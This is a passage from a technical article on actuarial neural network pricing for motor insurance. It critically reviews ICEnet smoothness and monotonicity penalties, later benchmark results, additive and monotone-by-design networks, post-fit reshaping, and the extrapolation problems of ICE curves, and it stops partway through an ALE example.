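| 1 | 0.23236 | 0.23840 |
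| 10 | 0.23332 | 0.23947 |
| 100 | 0.23484 | 0.24099 |
| 1,000 | 0.23684 | 0.24375 |
| 10,000 | 0.23965 | 0.24744 |
| 100,000 | 0.24212 | 0.25018 |

The starting network had a lower deviance than every penalised network on both the validation and the test data. The penalised networks were trained further, with the much noisier claims as the target instead of the ensemble's predictions. This further training must explain the 0.00027 rise in test deviance at λ = 0.00001, where the penalty is negligible. The higher deviances alone therefore don't show that the penalty makes predictions worse at the best choice of λ.

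The network with λ = 0.00001 is therefore a fairer baseline for the effect of the penalty. The network with λ = 1 has a test deviance 0.00016 lower than this baseline, a difference that could be due to chance in a single run. Test deviance shows no trend for λ up to 1, so within that range an actuary has no reason to prefer less smoothing on grounds of accuracy.

Above λ = 1, the network's predictions get steadily worse as λ increases. At λ = 10, its test deviance is about the same as the additive model's, so it has lost roughly the advantage it gained from interactions. At λ = 100, it predicts no better than the GLM. At λ = 100,000, it keeps only about a quarter of the starting network's improvement over predicting the same frequency for everyone.

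The main French ICEnet also used weights above 1 and still had an average deviance of 0.2388, but its smoothness weight was above 1 only for driver age. So much of the loss of accuracy at λ = 10 in the sweep probably comes from smoothing the other four covariates too strongly. Using a single λ for all penalties is convenient for an experiment but a poor way to tune a pricing model.

The average curves at λ = 1 kept many features of the starting network's curves but were smoother and less extreme. At λ = 100,000, the curves for the bonus-malus score, vehicle age and population density were much flatter, while those for driver age and vehicle power still varied considerably.

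Some of that variation is probably real, at least for driver age. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* fitted a small model to driver age and population density alone and found a higher claim frequency between ages 40 and 50, although the model was not given that age group as a category. A moderate smoothness penalty can leave a bump ten years wide, but a monotonicity penalty on driver age would remove it.

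### What happened to the curves

The penalties changed the curves much more visibly than they changed the deviance. The plain networks' average curves were rough for the bonus-malus score, density and vehicle age, and sometimes fell where the frequency should rise. The ICEnets' average curves were smoother for all five covariates in all ten runs, and appeared to rise throughout for the three covariates with a monotonicity penalty.

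The ten ICEnets' predictions were also closer to one another. This is useful to an insurer, whose prices should not depend on the random starting weights. It is weaker evidence that the curves are right, because the penalty pushes every run towards the same kind of shape. With a very heavy penalty, all ten networks could produce the same flat line even if the true relationship were not flat.

Richman and Wüthrich also calculated the smoothness and monotonicity penalties of each test policy's ICE curves under one plain network and one ICEnet, then subtracted the plain network's penalties from the ICEnet's. Most of the differences were close to zero, but the distributions had a long tail of large improvements. The ICEnet thus made little difference to curves that were already acceptable and greatly improved many of the bad ones. For a few policies, the curves for bonus-malus score and density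 became slightly less monotone. Richman and Wüthrich found that this happened when the plain network's curves were already monotone and the ICEnet altered them somewhat.

These scores come from policies the networks had not seen in training, so the constraints carry over to new customers. But the scores measure the same quantities the ICEnet was trained to reduce. An actuary can't use them to judge whether the smoother price is closer to the customer's true risk.

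Four policies show what the changes look like:

| Policy | Covariate | Plain network | ICEnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4282 | Population density | Frequency falls | Frequency rises |
| 41516 | Vehicle power | Frequency falls | Frequency rises |
| 14039 | Driver age | Very rough curve | Much smoother curve |
| 16760 | Vehicle age | Exceptionally high predictions | Much lower predictions |

For policies 4282 and 41516, the ICEnet reversed the direction of an effect. This is an improvement if the plain network had learned a chance pattern, but if density really does lower the risk for drivers like the one in policy 4282, the ICEnet has removed a real interaction. We can't tell which is true from a single policy's claims record. Richman and Wüthrich regard the lower predictions for policy 16760 as a welcome side effect, because they argue that an insurer would be very unlikely to accept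 a customer with such a high expected frequency.

They chose these policies because the plain network's curves for them were among the least monotone or least smooth in the test set, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Curves are extreme partly by chance, so another plain network with different starting weights would probably also have produced better curves for these policies. The scores for the whole test set don't have this problem, but comparing two plain networks would have shown how much those scores change without a penalty.

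### The flattened bonus-malus curve

The average curve for the bonus-malus score changed the most. It climbs almost vertically at the highest scores in the plain networks but is much flatter in the ICEnets. Richman and Wüthrich give two reasons: a sudden steep climb has large third differences, and few policies have such high scores, so the penalty outweighs the data.

The full ICEnet makes the imbalance worse because its pseudo-data extends every policy's ICE curve across the whole grid, up to the highest score. All 610,206 training policies, including those of careful drivers with a score of 50, contribute to the penalty on the steep part of the curve. Only the few policies with very high scores supply claims data there. If they were 0.1 percent of the portfolio, there would be a thousand penalised curves for each policy with relevant data.

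Flattening the curve may be a mistake, because drivers with the highest scores have the worst claims records. An insurer that charges them too little will lose money on them and attract more of them. The error would barely change the overall deviance. If 68 of the test policies, or 0.1 percent, had a true frequency of one claim a year and the model predicted half of that, the expected mean deviance at the average exposure of 0.53 years would rise by only 0.0002, less than the standard deviation between training runs.

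Later work gives some reason to doubt the flat curve. *Tab-TRM* (2026) describes a network without a smoothness penalty, in which the effect of the bonus-malus score is approximately linear on the logarithmic scale. Each extra point multiplies the frequency by about the same factor, so the curve gets steeper as the score rises. However, this result comes from average slopes within bins, which are weak evidence about the few policies with the highest scores.

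A double-lift chart, which Wüthrich recommends for comparing two sets of prices, would be a more direct test. An actuary would sort the test policies by the ratio of the ICEnet's prediction to the plain network's, divide them into, say, 20 groups with equal exposure, and compare both models' average predictions with the observed frequency in each group. If the ICEnet's predictions are too low for drivers with high scores, the groups with the lowest ratios should have more claims than it predicts. With 2,644 test claims, each group would have about 132, and chance would move its frequency by about 9 percent. The chart could detect an error as large as a halved price if it affected most of a group, but not the small differences that smoothing makes to most policies.

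Richman and Wüthrich suggest changing the form of the penalty for this covariate if the insurer needs a particular shape. For example, one could lower the smoothness weight at high scores or weight each part of the curve by the number of policies there.

### The Local ICEnet

The Local ICEnet penalises each curve only near the policy's own covariate value. Its average test deviance was 0.2386, with a standard deviation of 0.00022, and its ensemble scored 0.2383. The plain network's 0.2387 is higher by less than the standard error of about 0.00013, and the two ensembles have the same score to four decimal places. Richman and Wüthrich conclude that the Local ICEnet outperforms the plain network and loses less accuracy than the full ICEnet, but it would be safer to say that it predicted about as well as the plain network.

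It also enforced the constraints less well. Its average curves were a little rougher than the full ICEnet's. Individual policies' scores improved for most covariates, but not for the bonus-malus score or density. For the most extreme policies, its curves were similar to the full ICEnet's.

The short windows could explain both results. Under the Local ICEnet, a driver with a score of 50 adds nothing to the penalty at a score of 200. The penalty there comes only from policies with scores close to 200, which also supply the data there, so the penalty and the data are somewhat better balanced at the extremes. But the evaluation scores cover each policy's full ICE curve, including the parts outside the window.

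The published results don't separate the benefit of the local method from the effect of weaker smoothing. A fair comparison would adjust the weights until both versions produced equally smooth curves near the customers' actual values, then compare their deviance.

### Scores since 2024

Several later networks have lower deviances on the same split. *The Credibility Transformer* uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with the covariates in place of words. In 10 percent of training steps, its first version predicts without any information about the policy, so it learns the portfolio average. This imitates credibility theory, the actuarial practice of weighting individual against collective experience. A larger version has about 320,000 parameters.

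*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* adds up 45 terms, one for each covariate and each pair of covariates, and all the terms share one small network. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) gives the transformer the claims records of similar policies along with the policy it is pricing. *Tab-TRM* refines its prediction by applying the same two small networks repeatedly.

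| Model | Year | Average test deviance | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICEnet, both penalties | 2024 | 0.2388 | 0.2385 |
| ICEnet, monotonicity only | 2024 | 0.2385 | 0.2382 |
| Credibility Transformer, first version | 2024 | 0.23788 | 0.23711 |
| Credibility Transformer, larger version | 2024 | 0.23670 | 0.23577 |
| Pairwise interaction network | 2025 | 0.23740 | 0.23667 |
| Credibility Transformer with similar policies | 2025 | 0.23710 | 0.23676 |
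| Tab-TRM | 2026 | 0.23666 | 0.23589 |

The score for the larger Credibility Transformer is the best of four settings, but the ensembles for all four scored between 0.23577 and 0.23607. Its deviance is about 0.0027 lower than that of the ICEnet's ensemble, a larger gap than the one between a GLM and the plain network in the ICEnet study. The ICEnet was not designed to have the lowest deviance, and its network is deliberately simple, but an insurer that chooses it today loses more accuracy from the old network than from the penalties.

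The penalties need only the model's predictions on pseudo-data and a way to adjust its weights, so they could also be applied to other networks, such as a transformer. It is unknown whether the loss of accuracy would stay as small, because a stronger network might gain its accuracy from real detail that a smoothness penalty would remove, or from interactions that the penalty would preserve.

Scores from other versions of the French data can't go into this table. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) starts from the same source and reports test deviances of 0.4662 for a GLM and 0.4615 for a neural network. Differences in data cleaning and in the definition of the average can easily put scores this far from those in the table. For example, dividing the total deviance by years of exposure instead of the number of policies would turn 0.2387 into 0.45. Relative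 improvements are easier to compare. The network is about 1 percent better than the GLM in that paper, as is Richman and Wüthrich's plain network on their split.

None of the later papers with scores in the table uses the ICEnet as a benchmark. Laub and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the roughness penalty in their Actuarial Neural Additive Model, but that model is a different kind of network. The evidence on the ICEnet's accuracy and curves therefore still comes from its inventors' experiments.

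In the French experiment, the smoothness weights in the code of Richman and Wüthrich's preprint are ten times those in the article. Both report the same deviances, so anyone repeating the experiment can't tell from the deviances which weights were used and will first have to choose between them.

Richman and Wüthrich also acknowledge that they tested the method only on simulated data with normal noise and on claim frequency, not on the cost per claim or the total cost of a policy. They add that they did not compare the ICEnet with a GLM smoothed by hand by an actuary, the alternative many insurers already use.

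## Smoothness and monotonicity by design, or by correction after fitting

A modeller can build a network whose curves are easier to control instead of penalising the curves of an unconstrained network. The Actuarial Neural Additive Model of Laub and colleagues, for example, gives each covariate its own small network.

### One small network per covariate

The model adds up the outputs of its small networks on the log scale:

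$$\log f(x) = \beta + \sum_j s_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

Each shape function $s_j$ comes from a network that receives only covariate $j$, and each $h_{jk}$ from one that receives only covariates $j$ and $k$.

Without terms for pairs of variables, the other terms don't depend on age, so on the log scale every policy's ICE curve for age is the same shape function, moved up or down by a constant. One plotted curve shows exactly how the model uses age for every customer, and smoothing it smooths every ICE curve without having to penalise thousands of them. Laub and colleagues evaluate each smoothed shape function at 1,000 points however many policies there are, whereas the ICEnet needs a new set of curves for every policy.

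With pairs, the ICE curve of policy $i$ for covariate $j$ becomes

$$s_j(a) + \sum_{k} h_{jk}(a, x_{ik}) + \text{constant},$$

so the curves are parallel only for policies with the same values of the covariates that interact with $j$. An actuary can still see the whole model by plotting a line for each covariate and a heat map for each pair.

In exchange for this transparency, the model has no interactions among more than two variables. If young drivers of powerful cars were a much worse risk in cities but not in the country, the model would need a function of age, power and density together. Laub and colleagues stop at pairs because larger interactions are hard to plot.

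They also keep the number of terms small. The procedure first fits ten simple models without pairs and ranks the covariates by the variance of their shape functions. The modeller decides how many to keep. The procedure then adds each pair of the remaining covariates to the model in turn and keeps the pairs that most reduce the validation loss. In the final training run, an extra penalty discourages overlap between a pair's function and the shape functions of its two covariates. Without this penalty, part of the effect of age could be absorbed by a pair's function, making the plotted curve for age misleading.

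### A penalty on bends and a lattice for direction

To make the shape functions smooth, Laub and colleagues penalise absolute second differences on an evenly spaced grid $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with spacing $h$:

$$\lambda \sum_{u=2}^{K-1} \left|\frac{s(a_{u+1}) - 2s(a_u) + s(a_{u-1})}{h^2}\right|.$$

The zigzag premium from the first section has values of 0, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04 on the log scale. Its second differences are −0.05 and +0.05, so its penalty is $0.10\lambda$ at a spacing of one year. A straight line has no penalty, so the shape function approaches a straight line on the log scale as λ grows. That line is an ordinary GLM term, with the same percentage change at every step. Because the penalty applies on the log scale, high-risk and low-risk drivers receive the same amount of smoothing, unlike in the ICEnet.

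The penalty applies only to the shape functions of single covariates, because Laub and colleagues worried that too many penalty terms would harm the predictions. For the two drivers whose prices zigzag in opposite directions while their average rises steadily, the model could put the steady rise in the shape function for age and the zigzags in the shape function for a pair of covariates, where no penalty would smooth them. An actuary who relies on the smooth plot for age would miss the zigzags, so the heat maps for pairs need checking too.

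For monotonicity, the model replaces the small network with a lattice. In one dimension, a lattice is a row of values $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_{M-1}$ at evenly spaced points, joined by straight lines. The function rises everywhere if

$$c_{a+1} \geq c_a \quad \text{for every } a,$$

because the slope of each line has the same sign as the difference between its two ends. There is no room for a dip between grid points, as there is with a penalty. In two dimensions, the lattice has a value at each corner of a grid of rectangles and interpolates inside them. Its slope in one direction is a weighted average of the slopes along two opposite edges, so ordering the values along each edge is again enough.

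Ordinary training could break the ordering, so each training step ends by moving the lattice values to the nearest ordered ones. If a step leaves neighbouring values of 0.10 and 0.08, and no other values affect the adjustment, both become 0.09. With many values, the software cycles through the inequalities, enforcing one at a time, and runs ten cycles by default. The ordering is guaranteed only if enough cycles are run, but an actuary can confirm it by reading the values in sequence.

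If a monotone covariate also appears in a pair, that pair needs a lattice too. The total then rises with the covariate because each term containing it does, provided each term has a positive weight.

### Results on simulated and Belgian data

Laub and colleagues simulated two data sets of 50,000 claim costs, one with low noise and one with high noise. Two of the ten covariates acted alone, six acted in three pairs, and two had no effect. They also modelled claim counts on 163,212 Belgian motor policies, using seven covariates and five pairs of covariates, with a lattice for the bonus-malus level.

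The rivals were a GLM, a spline-based additive model, a gradient boosting machine and a plain network, along with two models designed to be interpretable. The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model made of trees, and LocalGLMnet is a network that gives each policy its own GLM coefficients. The ICEnet was not among the rivals. The scores are mean negative log-likelihoods on test data, where lower is better:

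| Model | Simulated, low noise | Simulated, high noise | Belgian claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM | 2.64 | 5.17 | 0.3803 |
| Additive model with splines | 1.69 | 4.28 | 0.3840 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1.80 | 4.45 | 0.3801 |
| LocalGLMnet | 2.10 | 4.72 | 0.3797 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 1.72 | 4.57 | 0.3798 |
| Plain network | 2.16 | 4.86 | 0.3795 |
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | 1.65 | 4.25 | 0.3788 |

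The simulations favour additive models, because the true formula contains only effects of single variables and pairs of variables. The large lead over the plain network is therefore weak evidence of how the models would compare on data with more complicated interactions. The boosting machine also had a lower mean absolute error in both simulations. Laub and colleagues removed outliers before splitting the data, 0.8 percent of the observations in the first set and 4 percent in the second. The test therefore leaves out the most expensive claims, which matter greatly to an insurer.

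The simulated curves also show how hard it is to choose the penalty weight. The model smoothed away some real turning points in one covariate's effect when there was little noise, but its curves were too jagged when there was a lot of noise and more smoothing would have helped. Laub and colleagues chose the weight and seven other settings together by validation likelihood, which measures only fit.

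The Belgian comparison is more informative, because nobody designed those data to suit the model. The model's lead over the plain network is 0.0007, or 0.0014 in deviance, almost as large as the plain network's own lead over the GLM. With about 32,600 test policies, the standard deviation of such a difference due to chance is roughly 0.0002 if the two models' predictions typically differ by 10 percent, or 0.0004 if they differ by 20 percent. The lead is probably more than luck in the test data, but with one score per model, we can't tell how much it would vary between training runs.

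On the Belgian data, the spline model did worse than the GLM. This looks odd, because an additive model with splines clearly beat the GLM on the French data, and a spline model can reproduce a GLM's straight-line effects. The cause may be how the Belgian spline model was fitted or its smaller set of covariates. Of the competing models, it is the most similar to the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, so its weak score leaves open whether an insurer needs small networks or could get the same result from well-fitted splines.

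### Networks that can only rise

Networks that are not additive can guarantee monotonicity too. The oldest method, from 1993, requires non-negative weights, so with increasing activation functions, raising a covariate can never lower the output. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a version for cases where only some covariates have a known direction of effect. In the first layer, weights from a covariate that should raise the prediction are positive, weights from one that should lower it are negative, and the rest are unconstrained. All weights in later layers are positive. Training can keep a weight positive by using its absolute value or its square. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, prefer the square because it is differentiable everywhere.

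Non-negative weights limit a ReLU network to convex functions, whose slope never falls. This is because the ReLU is itself convex, and non-negative sums and compositions of rising convex functions are also convex. Such a network could fit a log frequency that rises faster and faster with the bonus-malus score, but not one that levels off. Older designs avoided this with S-shaped activation functions, which flatten out at both ends. Their gradients almost vanish on the flat parts, so training can stall.

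Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that ReLU networks avoid the problem if their weights are non-positive instead. For example, the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has a weight of −1 before the ReLU and another after it, so it rises, but it levels off at $x = 1$. Four layers with non-positive weights can approximate any rising function. In practice, Sartor and colleagues let each weight $w$ take either sign and choose the activation to match. A positive weight multiplies $\max(0, x)$ and a negative one multiplies $\max(0, -x)$, so both products rise with $x$.

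They compared this network with eight other monotone models on five data sets, none of them from insurance. It had the best or joint best score on all five, but usually by a small margin. On the car fuel consumption data, its squared error was 7.34, compared with 7.44 for the next best model and 10.31 for a non-negative network with S-shaped activations. The largest gain over the next best model was in predicting heart disease, where accuracy rose from 90 to 94 percent. The comparison did not include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't measure how the guarantee affects accuracy.

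Another approach leaves the weights free and checks the result. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, train a ReLU network with a monotonicity penalty and then search for its lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range of the covariates. If that slope is negative, they raise the penalty weight and train again. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in covariate $\ell$ is

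$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i a_i\, w_{i\ell}\, z_i,$$

where $w_{i\ell}$ is the weight from the covariate to unit $i$, $a_i$ is the unit's weight in the output, and $z_i$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. In the three-unit zigzag, the slopes between corners are 0.03, −0.02 and 0.03, so the lowest is −0.02 and the network fails.

With many covariates and units, there are too many possible combinations of active units to list. Liu and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a method for optimising when some variables are yes-or-no choices. It can rule out whole groups of combinations at once, but finding an exact answer becomes impractical at around 1,000 such choices. For deeper networks, they split the layers into two-layer blocks and require every block to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even if one of its blocks isn't.

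The search covers cases that a plot of individual curves can miss. For a network trained on criminal reoffending data, Liu and colleagues found a person whose prediction moved in the right direction when each of the four monotone covariates changed separately, but in the wrong direction when several changed together.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, limit how steeply the network can fall and then add a line that rises at least as fast:

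$$f(x) = g(x) + L\sum_{j \in M} x_j, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\right| \leq L.$$

Here $g$ is the network and $M$ is the set of covariates that should raise the prediction. The slope of $f$ in each covariate in $M$ lies between 0 and $2L$. Training keeps $g$ within the limit by rescaling the weights of each layer. ReLU networks lose much of their flexibility when limited this way, so Kitouni and colleagues use an activation function that sorts its inputs instead. LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, adopted the design to choose which particle collisions to record.

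A min-max network starts from groups of straight lines with non-negative slopes. It takes the highest line in each group and then the lowest of those results, which gives a rising function whose slope can increase or decrease. At any point, only one line determines the output, so training on that point adjusts only that line. *Smooth Monotonic Networks* (Igel, 2023) replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth versions in which every line has some influence. The conference version, *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024), reports that this predicts as well as other monotone models and needs less computation than the leading monotone networks.

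Four papers from 2026 extend this family. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* gives a formula for the slope of a smooth min-max network. The slope is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the lines' slopes, so it can never be negative. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* builds the smooth versions from power means, which approach the ordinary maximum and minimum as the power grows. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* feeds the maximum of each group of lines into another monotone network before taking the minimum, and proves that the result can approximate any rising function. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* models how the effect of each input persists or fades when inputs arrive over time. It also notes that lattices are already used in commercial ranking systems.

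### Which designs also smooth the curves

A network guaranteed to be monotonic can still make rough predictions. The networks of Sartor and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues have many corners because they use ReLU, and both designs allow a curve that rises in steps, as long as it never goes down.

The slope limit of Kitouni and colleagues can also stop a network from fitting noise. They fitted networks to a sine curve with one very noisy point. An ordinary network bent towards that point, but the limited network did not, because reaching it would have needed too steep a slope. However, the limit does not apply to changes in the slope, so it can still allow a zigzag. If the log frequency really falls by about 0.1 a year among young drivers, $L$ must be at least 0.1 for age, and the zigzag premium, with slopes of 0.03 and −0.02, is well within that limit.

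Smooth min-max networks have no corners at all, but a bend can still be very tight. A common smooth version of $\max(0, \text{age} - 42)$ is

$$\frac{1}{b}\log\left(1 + e^{\,b(\text{age} - 42)}\right),$$

where $b$ sets the sharpness. Its slope goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over $4.4/b$ years. At $b = 1$ the bend is gradual, but at $b = 20$ it takes less than three months. On a grid of whole years, that looks exactly like a ReLU corner.

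A modeller who needs smooth curves from any of these designs therefore still has to limit how sharply the curves bend, for example with a smoothness penalty. The ICEnet's penalty would work, since it uses only predictions and their gradients.

### Correcting a model after fitting

Reshaping corrects a trained model's predictions without changing the model. In *Prediction Rule Reshaping*, Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) compute what is in effect an ICE curve for each case and each monotone covariate. They replace each curve with the closest monotone one and read off the new prediction at the case's actual value. This step doesn't use the observed outcomes.

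If the price were not allowed to fall with age, the zigzag of €400, €412, €404 and €416 would become €400, €408, €408 and €416. The method averages the two prices that are in the wrong order and leaves the others unchanged. The result is monotone but still uneven, with steps of €8, €0 and €8. Bonakdarpour and colleagues consider only monotone and convex shapes, but an actuary could apply Whittaker–Henderson smoothing to each curve in the same way.

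With several monotone covariates, a case's curves must all give the same prediction at the case itself. The method handles each case separately, however, so the corrected predictions of two different cases can still be in the wrong order. Suppose the frequency should rise with both vehicle power and bonus-malus score, and a model makes these predictions:

| | Power 5 | Power 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
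| Score 55 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Score 60 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

For the policy with power 5 and score 60, the curve over scores falls from 0.200 to 0.100, and the correction raises the prediction to 0.1275. For the policy with power 6 and score 60, both curves rise, so the prediction stays at 0.110. The more powerful car now has the lower predicted frequency, although the original model's predictions for these two policies were in the right order.

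Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested reshaping on random forests with four data sets and found that it hardly changed accuracy. On 206,820 house sales, the mean error was 2.594 percent of the price both before and after reshaping. For predictions of diabetes progression, the squared error rose from 3,209 to 3,210.

Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, use isotonic recalibration for a different purpose, to make each price group pay for its own claims. They rank the policies by the model's prediction, then fit the rising step function that best matches the observed claims. The price of every policy on a step is the average claim of that group.

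Their example is a network that predicts the cost of 683 Swedish motorcycle claims. Recalibration reduced its 656 different predictions to 23 steps. Wüthrich and Ziegel then merged the top two steps, because the highest was based on a single observation. They prove that noisier data lead to fewer steps on average. The gamma deviance, a measure of fit for claim costs, fell from 1.496 to 1.452. However, it was calculated on the same claims that determined the steps, where isotonic regression is bound to improve it, so the fall is not evidence of better predictions for new customers.

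The new prices rise with the network's old prediction, not with any particular covariate. If the network wrongly predicts a higher cost at 42 than at 43, recalibration can at best make the two equal. It can also make a zigzag worse. Suppose €400 and €404 fall on a step with a price of €395, while €412 and €416 fall on the next one at €430. The customer's prices from age 41 to 44 become €395, €430, €395 and €430. Recalibrating an ICEnet would keep any monotone effect monotone but turn the smooth curves into step functions.

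Neither correction changes the network's weights, so ICE curves drawn from the network look the same as before. An actuary who wants to see what customers will pay has to draw the curves from the corrected predictions. Reshaping also makes pricing slower, because each quote needs whole curves instead of one prediction.

### Choosing between a penalty and a guarantee

Monotonicity is easier to guarantee than smoothness because it is a yes-or-no property, while smoothness is a matter of degree. A strict limit on how sharply a curve can bend would need a threshold that few actuaries could justify. Laub and colleagues build monotonicity into the lattice and use a penalty to encourage smoothness.

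The argument for a restricted model is strongest when even one violation is unacceptable. If an insurer has promised that a better claims record never raises the price, a penalty that works for 999 customers in 1,000 is not good enough. A lattice meets this requirement for every customer, and the actuary can verify it from a short list of numbers. The loss of accuracy also seems small. The additive model beat the plain network on the Belgian data, and the pairwise interaction network predicted better than the ICEnet on the French data.

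A penalty on a free network makes more sense when the requirement is a preference, or a belief that might be wrong. At a moderate penalty weight, strong evidence in the data can still produce a bend or a fall in the predictions, which is a sign that the actuary should re-examine the belief. A model guaranteed to be monotone would hide that evidence. A free network can also use interactions among three or more covariates. The best French transformer's ensemble had a deviance 0.0009 lower than the pairwise network's, a difference about 40 percent as large as the plain network's advantage over a GLM. Some of that difference may come from these larger interactions, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

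An insurer can make a different choice for each covariate. For the French portfolio, it could reasonably use a network whose predictions can only rise with the bonus-malus score, and train it with a smoothness penalty on the ICE curves for driver age. The order of prices along the bonus-malus scale would then no longer depend on a penalty weight, and the actuary could set the weight for age from the age curves alone.

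## When individual conditional expectation curves mislead as a check

An actuary who tunes a smoothness penalty by looking at ICE curves for driver age is judging the network partly on customers who don't exist. For example, the curve for a 45-year-old with a bonus-malus score of 50, the best possible, starts with an 18-year-old who has the same score. No such 18-year-old exists, because new drivers start at 100 and need years without a claim to reach 50. The network still makes a prediction for this driver, and the plot shows it on the same line as the prediction for the real policy.

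A model extrapolates when it predicts for a combination of values far from all the training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give retired children and people who finished high school before they were born as examples of such combinations in artificial rows.

### A curve through an empty region

Goldstein and colleagues built an example with a deliberate gap in the data. They simulated 1,000 cases from

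$$Y = 10X_1^2 + \mathbb{1}[X_2 \geq 0] + \text{noise},$$

with both covariates between −1 and 1. In a third of the cases both covariates were negative, in a third only $X_1$ was positive, and in a third only $X_2$ was positive. They were never both positive.

Goldstein and colleagues then fitted a random forest and drew its ICE curves for $X_1$. Every case with a positive $X_2$ has a negative $X_1$, yet the curves for these cases rise to the right of zero, roughly in proportion to $X_1^2$. The forest has extrapolated this shape from the cases with a negative $X_2$. The extrapolation happens to match the formula, but the training data, and therefore the curves, would have been the same if $Y$ had been flat in the empty quadrant.

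They address this by marking each case's observed value with a dot. On the curves for positive $X_2$, all the dots lie to the left of zero, which shows that no data support the rising half. Similarly, in their plot of predicted diabetes risk against skin-fold thickness, the highest curves belong mainly to younger people, for whom the effect of a thick skin fold is an extrapolation.

Dots work well with two covariates but are harder to read with more, because each dot marks one real case and the reader has to judge from the dots on similar curves how far the data extend. Two drivers of the same age and score may still differ in car, region and population density, so part of the plot can be full of dots even if none of them represents a policy like the one in question.

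### How far the predictions stray

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the problem on data where $Y$ equals $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second covariate, $x_2$, has no effect but is correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. Every ICE curve for $x_1$ should therefore be a straight line with slope 1. They trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 cases. The networks' curves followed the true line reasonably well where there were data but could depart far from it elsewhere. Predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners, where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ low or the reverse.

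Random forests made a more consistent mistake. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same rectangle. If a rectangle extends into an empty corner, its cases all lie somewhere along the diagonal, and they may have high values of both covariates or low values of both. As a result, $x_2$ appears to matter in the corners although it has no effect.

Hooker and Mentch also prove that a fitted linear model doesn't have this problem, because the slope of its ICE curves is the coefficient, however correlated the covariates are. The curves mislead when a flexible model is fitted to correlated covariates, as is usual in insurance.

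ICE curves can mislead even when a model predicts well. In Apley (2016), *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, a network with ten hidden units learned $Y = X_1 + X_2^2 + \text{noise}$ from 200 cases in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ were almost equal. It explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as the true formula could. Yet over 50 simulated data sets, many of its partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be very useful. Since partial dependence curves are averages of ICE curves, many of the ICE curves must have been wrong too.

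One response is to draw only the part of each curve that the data support. Hooker and Mentch used solid lines where $x_1$ was within two standard deviations of its expected value given the other covariates. They knew this distribution because they had simulated the data, but an actuary would have to estimate it. One way, described by Borgonovo and colleagues, is to convert each covariate to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and convert back. In an example with a correlation of 0.95, the new values stayed within the region covered by the real data. They developed the method to measure covariate importance, but it could also supply a plausible range of ages for each policy's curve.

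Hooker and Mentch point out that averaging only the solid parts would be a mistake. Suppose claims depend on the bonus-malus score and not on age. Every ICE curve for age is then flat. But older drivers tend to have better scores, so the curves that are solid at age 60 lie lower than those solid at age 20. The average of the solid parts therefore falls with age, even though age has no effect.

### What a penalty does with impossible cases

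The ICEnet's pseudo-data contain the same impossible rows. Suppose the empty-quadrant data had a grid of 100 evenly spaced values for $X_1$. A third of the cases have a positive $X_2$, and half of each of their curves lies in the empty quadrant, so one in six rows of pseudo-data would be impossible. The Local ICEnet's five-value windows would reach into the quadrant only for cases within two grid values of the edge, so about one row in 250 would be impossible.

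These rows matter because the network has a limited number of units and uses the same weights for every prediction. Smoothing the curves of impossible customers may therefore reduce its accuracy for real ones, and the empty region has no claims data to counteract the penalty. A similar imbalance between penalty and data flattened the French bonus-malus curve at high scores.

Applying the penalty to unlikely cases has some merit. An insurer that starts selling through a new broker may meet combinations it has never seen, and a smooth extrapolation is probably safer there than one that depends on the random starting weights. But the penalty also removes a useful warning. In a plain network, curves that fluctuate and differ between training runs are a sign that there is little or no data. An ICEnet's curves can look equally smooth whether a region contains thousands of policies or none.

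### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, uses only small changes around each case's real value. For driver age, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the range of ages into intervals.
2. For each policy, predict the frequency at the two ends of the interval that contains the driver's age, keeping the rest of the row fixed, and take the difference.
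3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest, then shift the curve so that its mean over the policies is zero.

Before the shift, the value at the upper end $a_u$ of interval $u$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{u} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[f(a_k,\, x_{i,-j}) - f(a_{k-1},\, x_{i,-j})\right],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of policies in interval $k$.

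Take four drivers who differ only in age and bonus-malus score, and a network that makes these predictions:

| Driver | Real age | Score | At age 20 | At age 30 | At age 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 22 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| B | 28 | 90 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
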